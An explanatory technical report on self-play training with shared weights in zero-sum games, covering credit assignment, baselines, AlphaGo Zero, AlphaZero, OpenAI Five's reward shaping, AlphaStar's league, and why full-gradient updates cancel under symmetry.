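# Self-play with shared weights: one policy on both sides of a zero-sum game

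## What is self-play with shared weights?

Self-play is a method of training a game-playing program by having it play against itself. Programmers have used versions of it since the 1950s, first for checkers, later for backgammon, chess and Go, and now for language models. In the version with shared weights, a single neural network picks the moves for both sides and is trained on the results from both. AlphaGo Zero (Go) and OpenAI Five (the video game Dota 2) learned this way, and AlphaStar (StarCraft II) did in part.

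Self-play with shared weights is attractive mostly for practical reasons. Nobody has to supply an opponent, and the opponent improves exactly as fast as the learner. *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a project that trains language models on such games, adds that the game engine computes the result, so nobody has to judge it, and that the supply of games is unlimited.

### One game, from first move to weight update

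In noughts and crosses, the network takes the board as input and outputs a probability for each free square. The network is a large formula containing many adjustable numbers, its *weights*. The weights determine the *policy*, which is the rule that turns what a player observes into probabilities of actions.

X moves first. The program runs the network on the empty board, gets nine probabilities and samples a square from them, say the centre. It then runs the network with the same weights for O and samples an edge square. The sides alternate until X completes a row with its fourth move. Each instance of the network playing one side is called a *copy*, so this game has two copies that share one set of weights.

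The game engine now gives each side a *reward*, a number that records how well that side did. X gets +1 and O gets −1. (In a draw, each would have got 0.) The *return* is the total reward one side collects in a game. The engine gave no rewards before the end of this game, so the returns are also +1 and −1.

*Reinforcement learning* is the family of methods that use such numbers to make well-rewarded behaviour more probable. The network isn't told which of X's four moves won the game, so the method has to divide credit for the final result among all the moves that led to it. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, calls this the problem of credit assignment. The simplest solution is to credit all four moves equally and rely on thousands of games to average out the mistakes.

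Moving first helps X, so a win for X is less of an achievement than a win for O. Suppose X's average return so far is +0.3 and O's is −0.3. These averages are the *baselines*, and the actual return minus the baseline is the *advantage*. X's advantage in this game is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and O's is −1 − (−0.3) = −0.7. Li and colleagues explain that subtracting a baseline reduces the noise in the update without changing its average direction, provided the baseline does not depend on the moves the side chose.

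Last comes the update. For every move, calculus supplies the direction in which to nudge the weights so that this move becomes more probable in this position. The training program multiplies each direction by the advantage of the side that made the move, and adds everything up:

change in weights ∝ sum over all moves of (return − baseline) × (direction that makes the move more probable)

X's four moves become a little more likely and O's three a little less. Both pushes land on the same weights. They need not collide, because X's moves answered different positions from O's. The next game starts with the new weights on both sides. (In practice the program collects a batch of games before each update.)

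Textbook reinforcement learning has one agent acting in an environment, with no separate opponent. Self-play fits a two-player game into this setup by making the opponent part of the environment. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, describes this as replacing the environment's algorithm with the agent's own. In Murphy's (2025) chess example in *Reinforcement Learning*, the program swaps the two players' pieces in the description of the board, applies the same policy to the swapped board, and treats the resulting move as part of the environment's response.

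### Some game theory

Noughts and crosses is a *zero-sum game*, meaning that the two sides' rewards always add up to zero. A *symmetric game*, such as rock-paper-scissors, gives both sides the same options and payoffs, so swapping sides changes nothing. Noughts and crosses is not strictly symmetric because X moves first, but it becomes symmetric if a coin toss decides who plays X.

A *best response* is a policy that earns the highest possible return against a given opponent. For example, the best response to someone who always plays rock is to always play paper. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each side, where no side can gain by changing only its own policy. Rock-paper-scissors has only one Nash equilibrium, in which both players choose each option a third of the time.

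*Exploitability* is how much more a best-responding opponent can gain against a policy than against equilibrium play. Suppose a player chooses rock 60% of the time and paper and scissors 20% each. An opponent who always plays paper wins 60% of rounds and loses 20%, an average gain of 0.4 a round. That opponent would average 0 against the equilibrium policy, so the player's exploitability is 0.4. A player who always plays rock has an exploitability of 1.

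The player who favours rock averages exactly zero against a copy of itself, as do the player who always plays rock and the equilibrium policy. In a symmetric zero-sum game, every policy averages zero against itself, so this score doesn't measure how good the policy is.

### Four arrangements under one name

Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues complained in *A Generalized Framework for Self-Play Training* that self-play had never been formally defined and that researchers had conflicting ideas of it. At least four arrangements are called self-play. This report distinguishes them by which player's rewards are used to update which weights.

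In shared-parameter self-play proper, both sides use *the same current weights*, as in the noughts-and-crosses game, and both players' returns train one network. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) gives a recent example in which a language model plays both sides of a game. The model can identify which player it is only from the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of its input. Each player has its own baseline because many games favour one role even when both sides play optimally.

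In training *against a frozen copy*, an earlier version of the weights plays as the opponent and no longer learns. Only the learner's moves and return enter the update, so if the learner loses, the update includes its −1 but not the opponent's +1. Hernandez and colleagues note that a fixed opponent makes the environment stable, which most convergence guarantees in reinforcement learning assume. The frozen copy can be recent or old, and one scheme they describe has a parameter that sets the range, from any earlier version to only the latest.

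Even the surveys blur the distinction between these two arrangements. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines "vanilla" self-play as competing against one's latest version, but its formula pairs each new policy with the one before it, so the opponent is a frozen copy one step old. What Hernandez and colleagues call "naive" self-play puts the newest policy in every seat. The two methods may produce almost the same games, but their updates differ because only one side's return counts in the first, while both sides' returns can count in the second.

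*Separately trained networks* give each side its own weights, which are updated using only that side's reward. *SPADE* (2026) describes R-Zero as starting with two identical copies of a language model and training them independently, one as a Challenger that sets problems and the other as a Solver. "Self-play" seems too loose a name for this, because the two copies have different weights after the first update.

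The remaining case is *one network in two different roles*. *SPADE*'s example is the Absolute Zero Reasoner, a single model that both proposes coding problems and solves them. The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's average success rate, so a problem that the solver gets right one time in four gives the proposer a reward of 0.75. The two rewards conflict, much as they do in a game, but proposing and solving are different tasks, whereas the players in a symmetric board game do the same task from opposite sides.

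### Samuel's checkers program and TD-Gammon

Histories of self-play usually begin with the checkers program that Arthur Samuel of IBM described in 1959. Samuel tried letting the program learn while it played both sides, with little success, and then split it into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its scoring formula after every move, while Beta kept one formula for the whole game. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's formula. If Beta won, Alpha got a black mark, and after three of these the program usually made a drastic change, setting the coefficient of the leading term in Alpha's formula to zero. This design does not match the accounts given by Zhang and colleagues, who cite the program for vanilla self-play, or by Hernandez and colleagues, who describe its two players as updating one shared evaluation function simultaneously.

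In the founding example of self-play, Samuel trained his program against a frozen copy, after getting disappointing results from the shared version. But when Alpha looked ahead, it used its own formula to choose the moves of both sides. Plaat argues more generally that any search of this kind already involves a sort of self-play, because the same algorithm chooses moves for both the player and the opponent.

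Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon, from the early 1990s, used one network to play both sides. In the version that *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* treats as the simplest case, the network has a single output, which estimates White's probability of winning. The program picks the move that maximizes this estimate on White's turn and the move that minimizes it on Black's. Training shifts each estimate towards the next one, and the last estimate towards the result, which is 1 if White won and 0 if Black did.

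Tesauro did not expect much of this. The untrained network moved at random, and its games could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in a normal game, but it still learned. Tesauro reported in 1995 that a later version, which also had hand-made features and a short look-ahead search, finished a 40-game session one point behind the former world champion Bill Robertie.

TD-Gammon's update involves no conflict between rewards. Training adjusts the weights to forecast White's chances accurately, which is as useful to Black as to White. The two sides conflict only when they choose moves, because White picks the move with the highest forecast and Black the one with the lowest. The textbook chapter *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* describes the same method for two-player zero-sum games with no hidden information, where one player tries to raise a single value and the other tries to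 lower it. The noughts-and-crosses network does have the conflict inside its update, which uses the two returns directly, each with its own sign.

### The puzzle

Murphy gives the usual account of reinforcement learning, in which an agent should choose the policy that maximises its expected sum of rewards. The network that played noughts and crosses received both +1 and −1 for the same game. Every game it plays against itself will give it either those two rewards or two zeros, so it has nothing to maximise, because the total is zero whether it plays well or at random.

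When one policy plays both sides of a zero-sum game, its return averaged over both seats is always zero, so Li and colleagues define the objective for one seat at a time. They work out how one player should change while the other player's behaviour stays the same, do this again with the players swapped, and add the two results together to get the update. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) proves that a common training method yields a game-related learning signal of exactly zero when it scores the same output in both roles within one group.

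The per-seat objective defines an update, but it doesn't explain what people mean when they say a trained agent "wants to maximise its reward". With a shared network, "its reward" is unclear because "it" is unclear. *How to Count AIs* (2026), on liability for AI agents, addresses a related legal problem. It asks whether seventeen running instances of the language model Claude are one agent or seventeen, and concludes that the identity of AI systems remains an unsolved problem. Those seventeen instances might be working towards the same end, but two copies in a zero-sum game have strictly opposed rewards, and at least three things could be considered the agent.

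One is the copy of the policy that plays one side of a single game. It gets exactly one return, +1 or −1, so the sentence is easy to apply to it. But the copy is gone when the game ends, and the update from its return changes only later copies.

Another is the policy for a side, meaning the network's behaviour whenever it plays X. This policy lasts from game to game and is always paired with X's returns. It has no weights of its own, so training generally cannot change it without also changing the policy for O. In rock-paper-scissors, where the sides need not be distinguished, the two policies may be the same.

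The weights persist between games, and training changes them, so they are the natural candidate for the thing that learns. But training uses both players' returns to update the same weights, so anyone who calls the weights the agent has to explain which return is the agent's reward, or accept the sum of the two, which is always zero.

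## How do AlphaGo Zero, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar reward each side?

The noughts-and-crosses program trained one network on two opposite returns by multiplying each move's update by the advantage of the side that made it. The three systems best known for self-play use more complicated methods. AlphaGo Zero converts the result of a game into a label for every position. OpenAI Five gives many small rewards during a game and adjusts them so that the two sides' rewards sum to zero. AlphaStar gives each learner its own weights and trains it mostly against other networks, so only a small share of its games involve one network with two opposed rewards.

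### AlphaGo Zero

In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. AlphaGo first learned by imitating human games. Its successor AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017, started with random play and learned only from games against itself. It won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a single network with two outputs. The first, p, gives a probability for each of the 361 points on the board and for passing. The second, v, estimates whether the player to move will win, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

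The input to AlphaGo Zero's network, like the rest of the design, depends on who is to move. It consists of 17 grids of zeros and ones, each the size of the board. Eight grids mark the stones of the player to move in the current position and the previous seven, and another eight mark the opponent's stones in the same positions. The last grid is all ones if Black is to move and all zeros if White is. If every stone changed colour and the turn passed to the other player, the first 16 grids would stay the same.

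The colour grid is necessary because the board doesn't show which player gets *komi*, the bonus points White receives for moving second (7.5 points in the match games). With komi, the same arrangement of stones can win for one colour and lose for the other. Apart from komi, the rules of Go treat the two colours alike.

### A search that moves for both colours

Before each move, AlphaGo Zero runs a *Monte Carlo tree search*, a look-ahead that builds a tree of possible continuations. It therefore doesn't simply play the move that the network rates highest. In training, each search runs 1,600 simulations and takes about 0.4 seconds.

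A simulation starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that the search has not yet evaluated. At each step it takes the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value that earlier simulations found after this move. U is a bonus that favours moves which the network considers probable but the search has rarely tried:

U = constant × (network's probability for the move) × √(visits to all moves here) ÷ (1 + visits to this move)

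The network then evaluates the new position once, and the program uses the resulting v to update the averages along the path. The search uses the same network to look for good moves for Black on Black's turns in the tree and for White on White's turns. The program bases each move of a self-play game on hundreds of these short simulated lines of play.

The value has to change sign at every step up the tree, because a position that is good for the player to move is bad for the player who has just moved. Suppose the search tries a Black move, a White move and another Black move, and the network gives the resulting position v = +0.5 for White, who is next to move. The second Black move then gets −0.5, the White move before it +0.5, and the first Black move −0.5. Each move's value is now from the viewpoint of the player who makes it, so both colours can follow the same rule and prefer moves with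 higher values.

The AlphaGo Zero paper describes this step as adding v and leaves the sign change implicit. *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) states explicitly that the target for a move's value is the inverse of the next position's value, except in single-player settings. A fragment of search code posted by davidADSP (2019) adds the new value to a position's total if the player to move there is also the player to move in the newly evaluated position, and subtracts it otherwise.

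After the last simulation, the program counts how often the search tried each move. For the first 30 moves of a training game, it picks each move at random in proportion to these counts, which keeps the games varied. After that, it plays the move the search tried most often. It also saves the search's probabilities, called π, for training.

### The label and the loss

AlphaGo Zero gives each finished game a single result, +1 or −1. It stores every position from the game with the search probabilities π and a label z, which is the result from the viewpoint of the player to move.

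A game of noughts and crosses is short enough to label by hand. The squares are numbered 1 to 9 from top left to bottom right. X takes the centre, O the top edge and X the top left corner, which forces O to block at the bottom right. X then takes the bottom left corner and threatens two lines. O can block only one, so X wins on the diagonal. The values of v below are invented, but plausible for a half-trained network.

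| Position | To move | Move played | z | v | (z − v)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | 5 | +1 | +0.3 | 0.49 |
| 2 | O | 2 | −1 | −0.3 | 0.49 |
| 3 | X | 1 | +1 | +0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | O | 9 | −1 | −0.6 | 0.16 |
| 5 | X | 7 | +1 | +0.8 | 0.04 |
| 6 | O | 4 | −1 | −0.9 | 0.01 |
| 7 | X | 3 | +1 | +0.9 | 0.01 |

Because X won, the four positions where X is to move are labeled +1 and the three where O is to move are labeled −1. No position gets both labels, because only one side is to move in it. The labels are also consistent, since raising the forecast for X in position 1 and lowering the forecast for O in position 2 both mean expecting X to win.

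Training changes the weights so as to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how far the outputs are from their targets:

loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the forecast. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities p equal the search probabilities π. The dot means multiplying π by log p for each move and adding up the products. The last term discourages large weights θ, and c is a small constant.

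If the search used 1,200 of its 1,600 simulations on one move, 300 on a second and 100 on a third, the search probabilities would be about 0.75, 0.19 and 0.06. If the network had given these moves probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the second term would be 0.96. It would fall to 0.70 if the network matched the search exactly.

This second term does not include the result z, so the network learns to imitate the search on the loser's turns just as much as on the winner's. In the example, if the search had strongly favoured O's block on square 9, training would make that move more probable even though O lost. The simpler method would have made all of O's moves less probable.

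In AlphaGo Zero, the reward therefore affects the policy only indirectly. Results train the forecast v, the forecast guides later searches, and those searches supply the targets for p. No step weights a side's moves by that side's return. TD-Gammon likewise used results only to train a forecast. AlphaGo Zero adds the target for p, which also comes from a search in which each side chooses moves for its own benefit.

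AlphaGo Zero learns from both Black's and White's turns, because each training batch contains 2,048 positions sampled uniformly at random from all positions in the latest 500,000 self-play games.

Shared-parameter self-play requires the same current weights on both sides, and AlphaGo Zero does not quite meet this definition. Every 1,000 training steps, the program tests the newest weights in 400 games against the best version so far. If the new version wins more than 55% of them, it becomes the best version and generates the next training games. Both sides in a training game always have identical weights, but these can be older than the weights being trained. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of such methods, allows for this by describing the second player's moves as coming from "some version of" the policy in training.

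### What AlphaZero changed

In December 2017 DeepMind followed AlphaGo Zero with AlphaZero. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied it to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, training a separate network for each game with almost the same method.

Chess and shogi can end in a draw, so z can now be 0, and v estimates the expected result instead of the probability of winning. Only a draw gives both sides' positions the same label. Lc0, an open-source chess program that builds on AlphaZero, replaces the single number with separate probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. The simplest way to turn these back into one value, according to Lc0's *Alphazero Primer*, is to subtract the probability of a loss from that of a win. A position with a 50% chance of winning and a 20% chance of losing is worth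 +0.3 to the player to move. For the opponent, the two probabilities are swapped, so the value is −0.3.

AlphaZero also dropped the contest for best version. It continually updates a single network and uses the latest weights to generate games, which makes it a cleaner example of shared-parameter self-play than AlphaGo Zero. In the version described in OpenSpiel's *alpha zero* documentation, each worker process creates two searches that share one model, plays them against each other and passes the game record to the learner.

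AlphaGo Zero got eight training examples from each Go position by rotating and reflecting the board, which doesn't change the position's meaning. Chess lacks this symmetry because pawns move only forwards and castling differs between the two wings, so AlphaZero doesn't use the extra examples, even for Go. Plaat notes that it still slightly outperformed AlphaGo Zero at Go. Like AlphaGo Zero, it receives the board from the viewpoint of the player to move, along with that player's colour.

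The colour still matters because White has an advantage in chess. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, AlphaZero won 25 of its 50 games as White but only 3 of its 50 as Black, and drew the rest. The colour input lets the network predict different results for White and Black, much as the noughts-and-crosses program kept separate baselines for X and O.

### OpenAI Five

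Dota 2 is a video game for two teams of five. Each player controls one character, called a *hero*, and a team wins by destroying the *ancient*, a building in the enemy's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. OpenAI Five, a program from OpenAI, beat the world champions in April 2019 after ten months of training.

In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) trained a network with about 159 million weights. A separate copy controls each of the five heroes on a team. These copies have the same weights and receive almost the same observations, but each has its own memory of the game and an extra input that identifies its hero. The latest weights control both teams in 80% of the training games and play against an older version in the remaining 20%.

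In OpenAI Five's self-play, the two teams usually differ even when they share the same weights. In training, the program draws each team's heroes at random from a pool of 17. The teams' corners of the map also differ slightly. Before either side had picked any heroes, the trained network gave the team called Radiant a 53% or 54% chance of winning, depending on who picked first. Human players also thought Radiant had an advantage.

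OpenAI added the older opponents to prevent *strategy collapse*, in which a program forgets how to play against most strategies because it only ever needs to beat its latest predecessor. Each old version has a quality score, and versions with higher scores get more games. When the latest weights beat an old version, its score falls by

0.01 ÷ (number of old versions × probability of choosing this one)

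If the old version wins, its score stays the same. Dividing by the probability corrects for some versions playing less often than others. Over time, versions that always lose stop appearing as opponents, and those that can still win keep appearing.

### Rewards for gold, towers and deaths

A reward that comes only at the end of a 45-minute game gives little help in deciding which of about 20,000 actions mattered. The OpenAI team therefore used their knowledge of Dota 2 to reward events that players generally consider good and to penalise bad ones. These are some of the main entries:

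| Event | Reward | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | +5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | +6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying an enemy tower | +2.25 to +4.5 | Every hero on the team |
| Losing the courier, which carries items | −2 | Every hero on the team |
| Dying | −1 | The hero |
| Gaining gold | +0.006 per unit | The hero |
| Gaining experience | +0.002 per point | The hero |
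| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero |

The −0.6 for killing an enemy only reduces the total reward for a kill, which also brings a lot of gold and experience. A barracks is worth more than a win at the start of the game, but the program multiplies every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play. After half an hour, a barracks is worth only about 1.3, while a win is still worth 5. Without this correction, most of the reward would come late in the game, when heroes are much more powerful, and training would put too little weight on the opening.

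These rewards do not sum to zero. If all ten heroes each collected 100 gold without fighting, every hero would earn +0.6. Because both teams use the same weights, a policy could in principle raise every hero's reward at once by avoiding fights and collecting gold. The table also lists a reward for destroying a tower but no penalty for losing one.

Berner and colleagues fix both problems by subtracting the average reward of the five enemies from each hero's reward. In the peaceful minute, every hero gets 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. When a tower worth 2.25 falls, the attackers still get +2.25 each and the defenders get −2.25 each. The reward for winning becomes +5 for the winners and −5 for the losers. The ten heroes' rewards always sum to zero, because subtracting a team's average from each of its five enemies removes exactly that team's total.

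### Team spirit

A further adjustment determines how far teammates share their rewards. OpenAI calls it *team spirit* and writes it as τ, a number between 0 and 1. If ρ_i is a hero's individual reward, the final reward is

r_i = (1 − τ) ρ_i + τ × (mean of ρ over the hero's team)

At τ = 0 each hero keeps its own reward. At τ = 1 all five get the team's average.

Suppose a hero on team A kills a hero on team B and gains 300 gold and 400 experience points. Ignoring changes in health and the correction for game time, the killer's raw reward is 1.8 + 0.8 − 0.6 = +2.0. The victim gets −1 for dying, and the other eight heroes get nothing. Team A's average is +0.4 and team B's is −0.2.

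| Hero | Raw reward | Minus enemies' average | With τ = 0.3 | With τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killer (team A) | +2.0 | +2.2 | +1.72 | +0.6 |
| Each of the other four on team A | 0 | +0.2 | +0.32 | +0.6 |
| Victim (team B) | −1.0 | −1.4 | −1.16 | −0.6 |
| Each of the other four on team B | 0 | −0.4 | −0.46 | −0.6 |
| Sum over all ten heroes | +1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Team spirit redistributes reward within each team without changing the team's total, which stays at +3.0 for A and −3.0 for B. Applying the two adjustments in either order gives the same result.

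When team spirit (τ) is 1, the game has two opposed rewards, one for each team, just as noughts and crosses has one for each player. Below 1, the ten heroes can each have a different reward, even though copies of the same network play all of them. Teammates' rewards can then conflict slightly, for example when two heroes could each collect the same gold. OpenAI raised τ from 0.3 to 1.0 during the main training run. The goal was always the success of the whole team, but sharing rewards less gave individual heroes a clearer signal while they were still learning to fight. In small-scale tests, a τ of 0 worked best at the very start of training, but 0.5 soon overtook it.

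None of these rewards is the same as winning. Berner and colleagues describe the reward function as a practical substitute for their real goal, which was to beat professional players. They also found that when they set a certain group of 128 learned weights to zero, the program won about 55% of games against its unaltered self, but its shaped reward stayed about the same. They believe training had missed this improvement because the reward hardly changed.

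The weight updates use advantages, as in the noughts-and-crosses program, and the method, *Proximal Policy Optimization*, also limits how much a single update can change the policy. Another network output predicts each hero's future reward, and this prediction is the baseline. Because games are so long, the program sends off the record of play in pieces of about 34 seconds instead of waiting for the game to finish. It uses the prediction in place of the rewards from the rest of the game.

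The paper does not specify whether updates use both teams' records or only one team's when the latest weights play both teams. If they use both, all ten players' rewards count, and they sum to zero at every moment of the game. If they use one, only five rewards count, and their sum can be positive or negative. In games against an older version, using the older team's record would probably hurt training more than help it. OpenAI found that training slowed considerably when the experience came from weights only about eight versions, a matter of minutes, out of date.

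### AlphaStar

StarCraft II is a video game about building an economy and an army, usually played one-on-one. Players choose one of three *races* (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and need different strategies. In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the game's highest league with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of active human players.

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained twelve networks side by side in what they call a league. Each network first learned to imitate human games and then had its own weights and its own learner:

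- Three *main agents*, one for each race, are the players that DeepMind eventually tested against humans.
- Three *main exploiters*, also one for each race, look for weaknesses in the main agents.
- Six *league exploiters*, two for each race, look for strategies that nobody in the league can beat.

The program periodically saves a frozen copy of each learner and adds it to the league as a possible opponent. Over 44 days, the league produced almost 900 of these frozen players. After saving a copy of a main exploiter, the program resets that exploiter to the imitation-trained weights. It resets league exploiters the same way a quarter of the time, and it never resets main agents.

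A main agent plays 35% of its games against the current main agents and 50% against past players from the whole league. The other 15% are against past main exploiters and earlier main agents that it can no longer beat. If there are no such opponents, it plays these games against the current main agents too.

When a main agent plays past players, the program more often picks the ones that are harder for the agent to beat. It chooses each opponent with a probability proportional to (1 − x)^k, where x is the main agent's win rate against that opponent. A larger k concentrates the games on the hardest opponents. If the main agent beats three past players 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, then with k = 2 their shares of the games would be about 1%, 28% and 71%. An opponent that always loses would get no games. Main exploiters often face opponents far stronger than themselves, so the program can use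 x(1 − x) instead, which favours opponents of about the same strength. With the same three win rates, the shares would be 18%, 50% and 32%.

Most league games do not pit identical weights against each other. The 35% of a main agent's games that Vinyals and colleagues call self-play includes games between different races, and each race's main agent has its own weights. If the program chose evenly among the three races, a main agent would meet its own current weights in about 12% of its games. Only three of the twelve learners are main agents, and every learner runs the same number of simultaneous matches, so the figure for the whole league would be about 3%. It would be at most one game in eight, even if every main agent played itself in all its self-play games and all of the flexible 15%.

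### AlphaStar's rewards

In AlphaStar, the winner of a match gets +1 and the loser −1, or both get 0 for a draw. DeepMind did not discount these results, so a win counts the same however late it comes. It also added *pseudo-rewards* for main agents. Before a game, the program picks a strategy from a human game, described for instance by the order of the first 20 buildings and units, and rewards the agent for staying close to it. Each type of pseudo-reward is active a quarter of the time. Training also penalizes the agent for straying from the policy that the network learned by imitation.

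Unlike OpenAI Five's small rewards, AlphaStar's pseudo-rewards are not zero-sum. Two players who closely follow their chosen strategies can both collect the full pseudo-reward, whoever wins. These rewards are meant to keep a variety of human strategies in play, because a program that explores at random is very unlikely to discover strategies such as building an air force and using it well.

In AlphaStar, each learner updates only its own agent's weights. When a main exploiter plays a current main agent, only the exploiter learns from the game. The main agent learns later, from its own games against a frozen copy of the exploiter. In a few games, a main agent plays against its own current weights, and the paper's description of the method does not specify whether the second player's moves are also used for training.

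During training, AlphaStar's baseline, which forecasts the result, can use what the opponent sees as well as what the agent sees. The agent chooses its moves without this forecast, so it gains no unfair advantage. In tests against a fixed set of opponents, the extra information raised the average win rate from 22% to 82%.

Vinyals and colleagues describe each agent's training as the search for a best response to a mixture of opponents. In most of AlphaStar's games, the learner and its opponent have different weights, and training uses only the learner's return. AlphaZero, by contrast, trains one set of weights on results from both sides of every game.

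### The four systems compared

| | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | OpenAI Five | AlphaStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | One network for both colours | One network for both colours | One network for all ten heroes when the latest weights play both teams | Twelve networks, each with its own learner |
| Opponents in training | The best version so far plays itself | The latest weights play themselves | Latest weights in 80% of games, older ones in 20% | For main agents: current main agents 35%, past players 50%, past exploiters and forgotten main agents 15% |
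| Reward | +1 or −1, as a label for the player to move | The same, with 0 for a draw | Many small rewards, minus the enemies' average, partly or fully shared within the team | +1, 0 or −1, plus pseudo-rewards for following human strategies |
| Side information | Own stones, opponent's stones, colour to move | Own pieces, opponent's pieces, colour to move | For each unit, whether it is on the hero's team; which hero the copy controls | For each unit, whether it belongs to the agent, the opponent or neither; the races |
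| Experience used for learning | Both colours | Both colours | One or both teams (the paper does not specify) | The learning agent's side |

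## If the two rewards cancel, what does training follow?

In a symmetric zero-sum game, a network that plays both sides, as AlphaZero's does, has an average return of zero against itself for every setting of the weights. Training therefore can't improve the network by changing the weights to raise that average. Instead, self-play programs apply each side's return only to the moves that side made, and the resulting update leads towards a policy that beats the current one.

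### A score that no weights can raise

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, describe such games with a single function. Let φ(v, w) be the expected result when a network with weights v plays a network with weights w, from v's point of view. Swapping the two networks reverses the sign:

φ(v, w) = −φ(w, v)

Balduzzi and colleagues call any function with this property a *functional-form game*. Its strategies are whole networks, not single moves, and φ depends on the network's design as well as the rules. For example, φ can be v's probability of beating w minus ½. Chess fits the description if a coin toss decides who plays White.

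With the same weights on both sides, the rule becomes φ(w, w) = −φ(w, w). Only zero equals its own negative, so φ(w, w) is zero for all weights.

A *gradient* is the direction of weight change that raises some quantity fastest. The *full gradient* of a side's expected return includes every effect of a weight change, including the effect on the opponent, which uses the same weights. Since φ(w, w) is the same for all w, the full gradient is zero.

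Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024), in *Best Response Shaping*, prove this by looking at individual moves. They want to train agents that cooperate in partly competitive games such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and one component of their method is self-play with the full gradient. They show that this component has no effect in a symmetric zero-sum game. Their proof has three steps:

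1. Take the record of any game and swap the two players. The game is symmetric and one policy plays both sides, so the swapped record is exactly as probable as the original. (The starting positions must also be equally likely from either viewpoint.) The first player's return in one record is the second player's return in the other, so both players have the same expected return.
2. The probability of a game is the product of the probabilities of all its moves and chance events. The weights affect both players' moves, so the full gradient multiplies the first player's return by the directions for every move in the game, including the opponent's. By the symmetry in step 1, using the second player's return instead would give the same average, and so would using half the sum of the two. Training on one player's return with the full gradient therefore amounts to training both players on a shared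 reward.
3. In a zero-sum game the two returns add up to zero in every single game. The shared reward is always zero, and so is its gradient.

OpenAI Five's team spirit illustrates step 2. If OpenAI had extended full reward sharing from the five heroes on a team to all ten in the game, each hero would have received one tenth of the total reward, which is always zero.

Suppose the first player in a game of rock-paper-scissors plays paper and the second plays rock. The first player's return is +1, so the full gradient makes both moves more probable, including the losing rock. In the mirrored game, the first player plays rock, the second plays paper, and the first player's return is −1, so the full gradient makes both moves less probable by the same amount. The two games are equally likely, so the two updates cancel on average.

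The proof only works if the game is symmetric. In noughts and crosses, X might average +0.3 when one network plays both sides and 0 when a better one does, so the full gradient of X's return need not be zero. But O's average is always the negative of X's, so the two full gradients cancel when the program adds them.

### Each return multiplies its own side's moves

Self-play programs that use returns directly avoid the cancellation by being selective about which moves each return multiplies. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, write out the update for a language model that plays both sides of noughts and crosses, a simplified poker game and a negotiation game. For a single game type, and without baselines, it is the same update as in the first noughts-and-crosses example, with the moves grouped by player:

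update = average of [ R₀ × Σ ∇log π(player 0's moves) + R₁ × Σ ∇log π(player 1's moves) ]

R₀ and R₁ are the two players' returns, and π(move) is the probability that the policy gave to a move. The gradient ∇log π(move) is the direction of weight change that makes the move more probable. The logarithm turns the product of all the move probabilities into a sum with one term per move, so the program can multiply the terms for each player's moves by that player's return alone.

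Suppose for now that the players have separate weights, a for player 0 and b for player 1. Let J(a, b) be player 0's expected return, so player 1's is −J(a, b).

Player 0's *one-sided gradient* is the direction of change in a that raises J while b stays fixed. Only player 0's moves depend on a, so only their log-probabilities appear in it, and it equals the first half of the update. Player 1's one-sided gradient is the direction of change in b that raises −J while a stays fixed, and it equals the second half. Now give both players the same weights again:

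self-play update = (slope of J in a) − (slope of J in b)

full gradient of player 0's return = (slope of J in a) + (slope of J in b)

The two expressions differ only in one sign. In a symmetric game, the slopes are equal and opposite when both players have the same weights, so they cancel in the full gradient. In the self-play update, the sign difference makes them add up to twice player 0's one-sided gradient. Training on only player 0's moves would change the weights in the same direction on average, but with half as much data from each game.

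Subtracting a baseline doesn't change this. In the noughts-and-crosses game, the advantages were +0.7 for X and −0.7 for O. These also sum to zero, but they multiplied the log-probability gradients of different moves.

Liu and colleagues write the update as the gradient of an objective J(θ), where θ denotes the shared weights. This notation is common but a little misleading. The two players' expected returns add up to a constant, which has zero gradient, so J(θ) can't be their sum.

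Programmers sometimes have to block the unwanted half of the full gradient. Machine-learning software calculates gradients automatically, and if the same weights appear twice in a formula, it counts both occurrences. A *stop-gradient* instruction makes the software treat one occurrence as a constant. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) trains a language model on comparisons between two answers, one from the current policy and one from an alternative policy. It puts a stop-gradient on the alternative policy in case that policy depends on the same weights. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) samples both answers independently from the current policy.

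*Competitive Policy Optimization* (2020) keeps the players' gradient terms separate in another way. It uses one model for both players, calculates a gradient term for each player from that player's own actions, and updates the shared weights twice. The paper tests this on a simple soccer game and notes that other self-play updates are possible.

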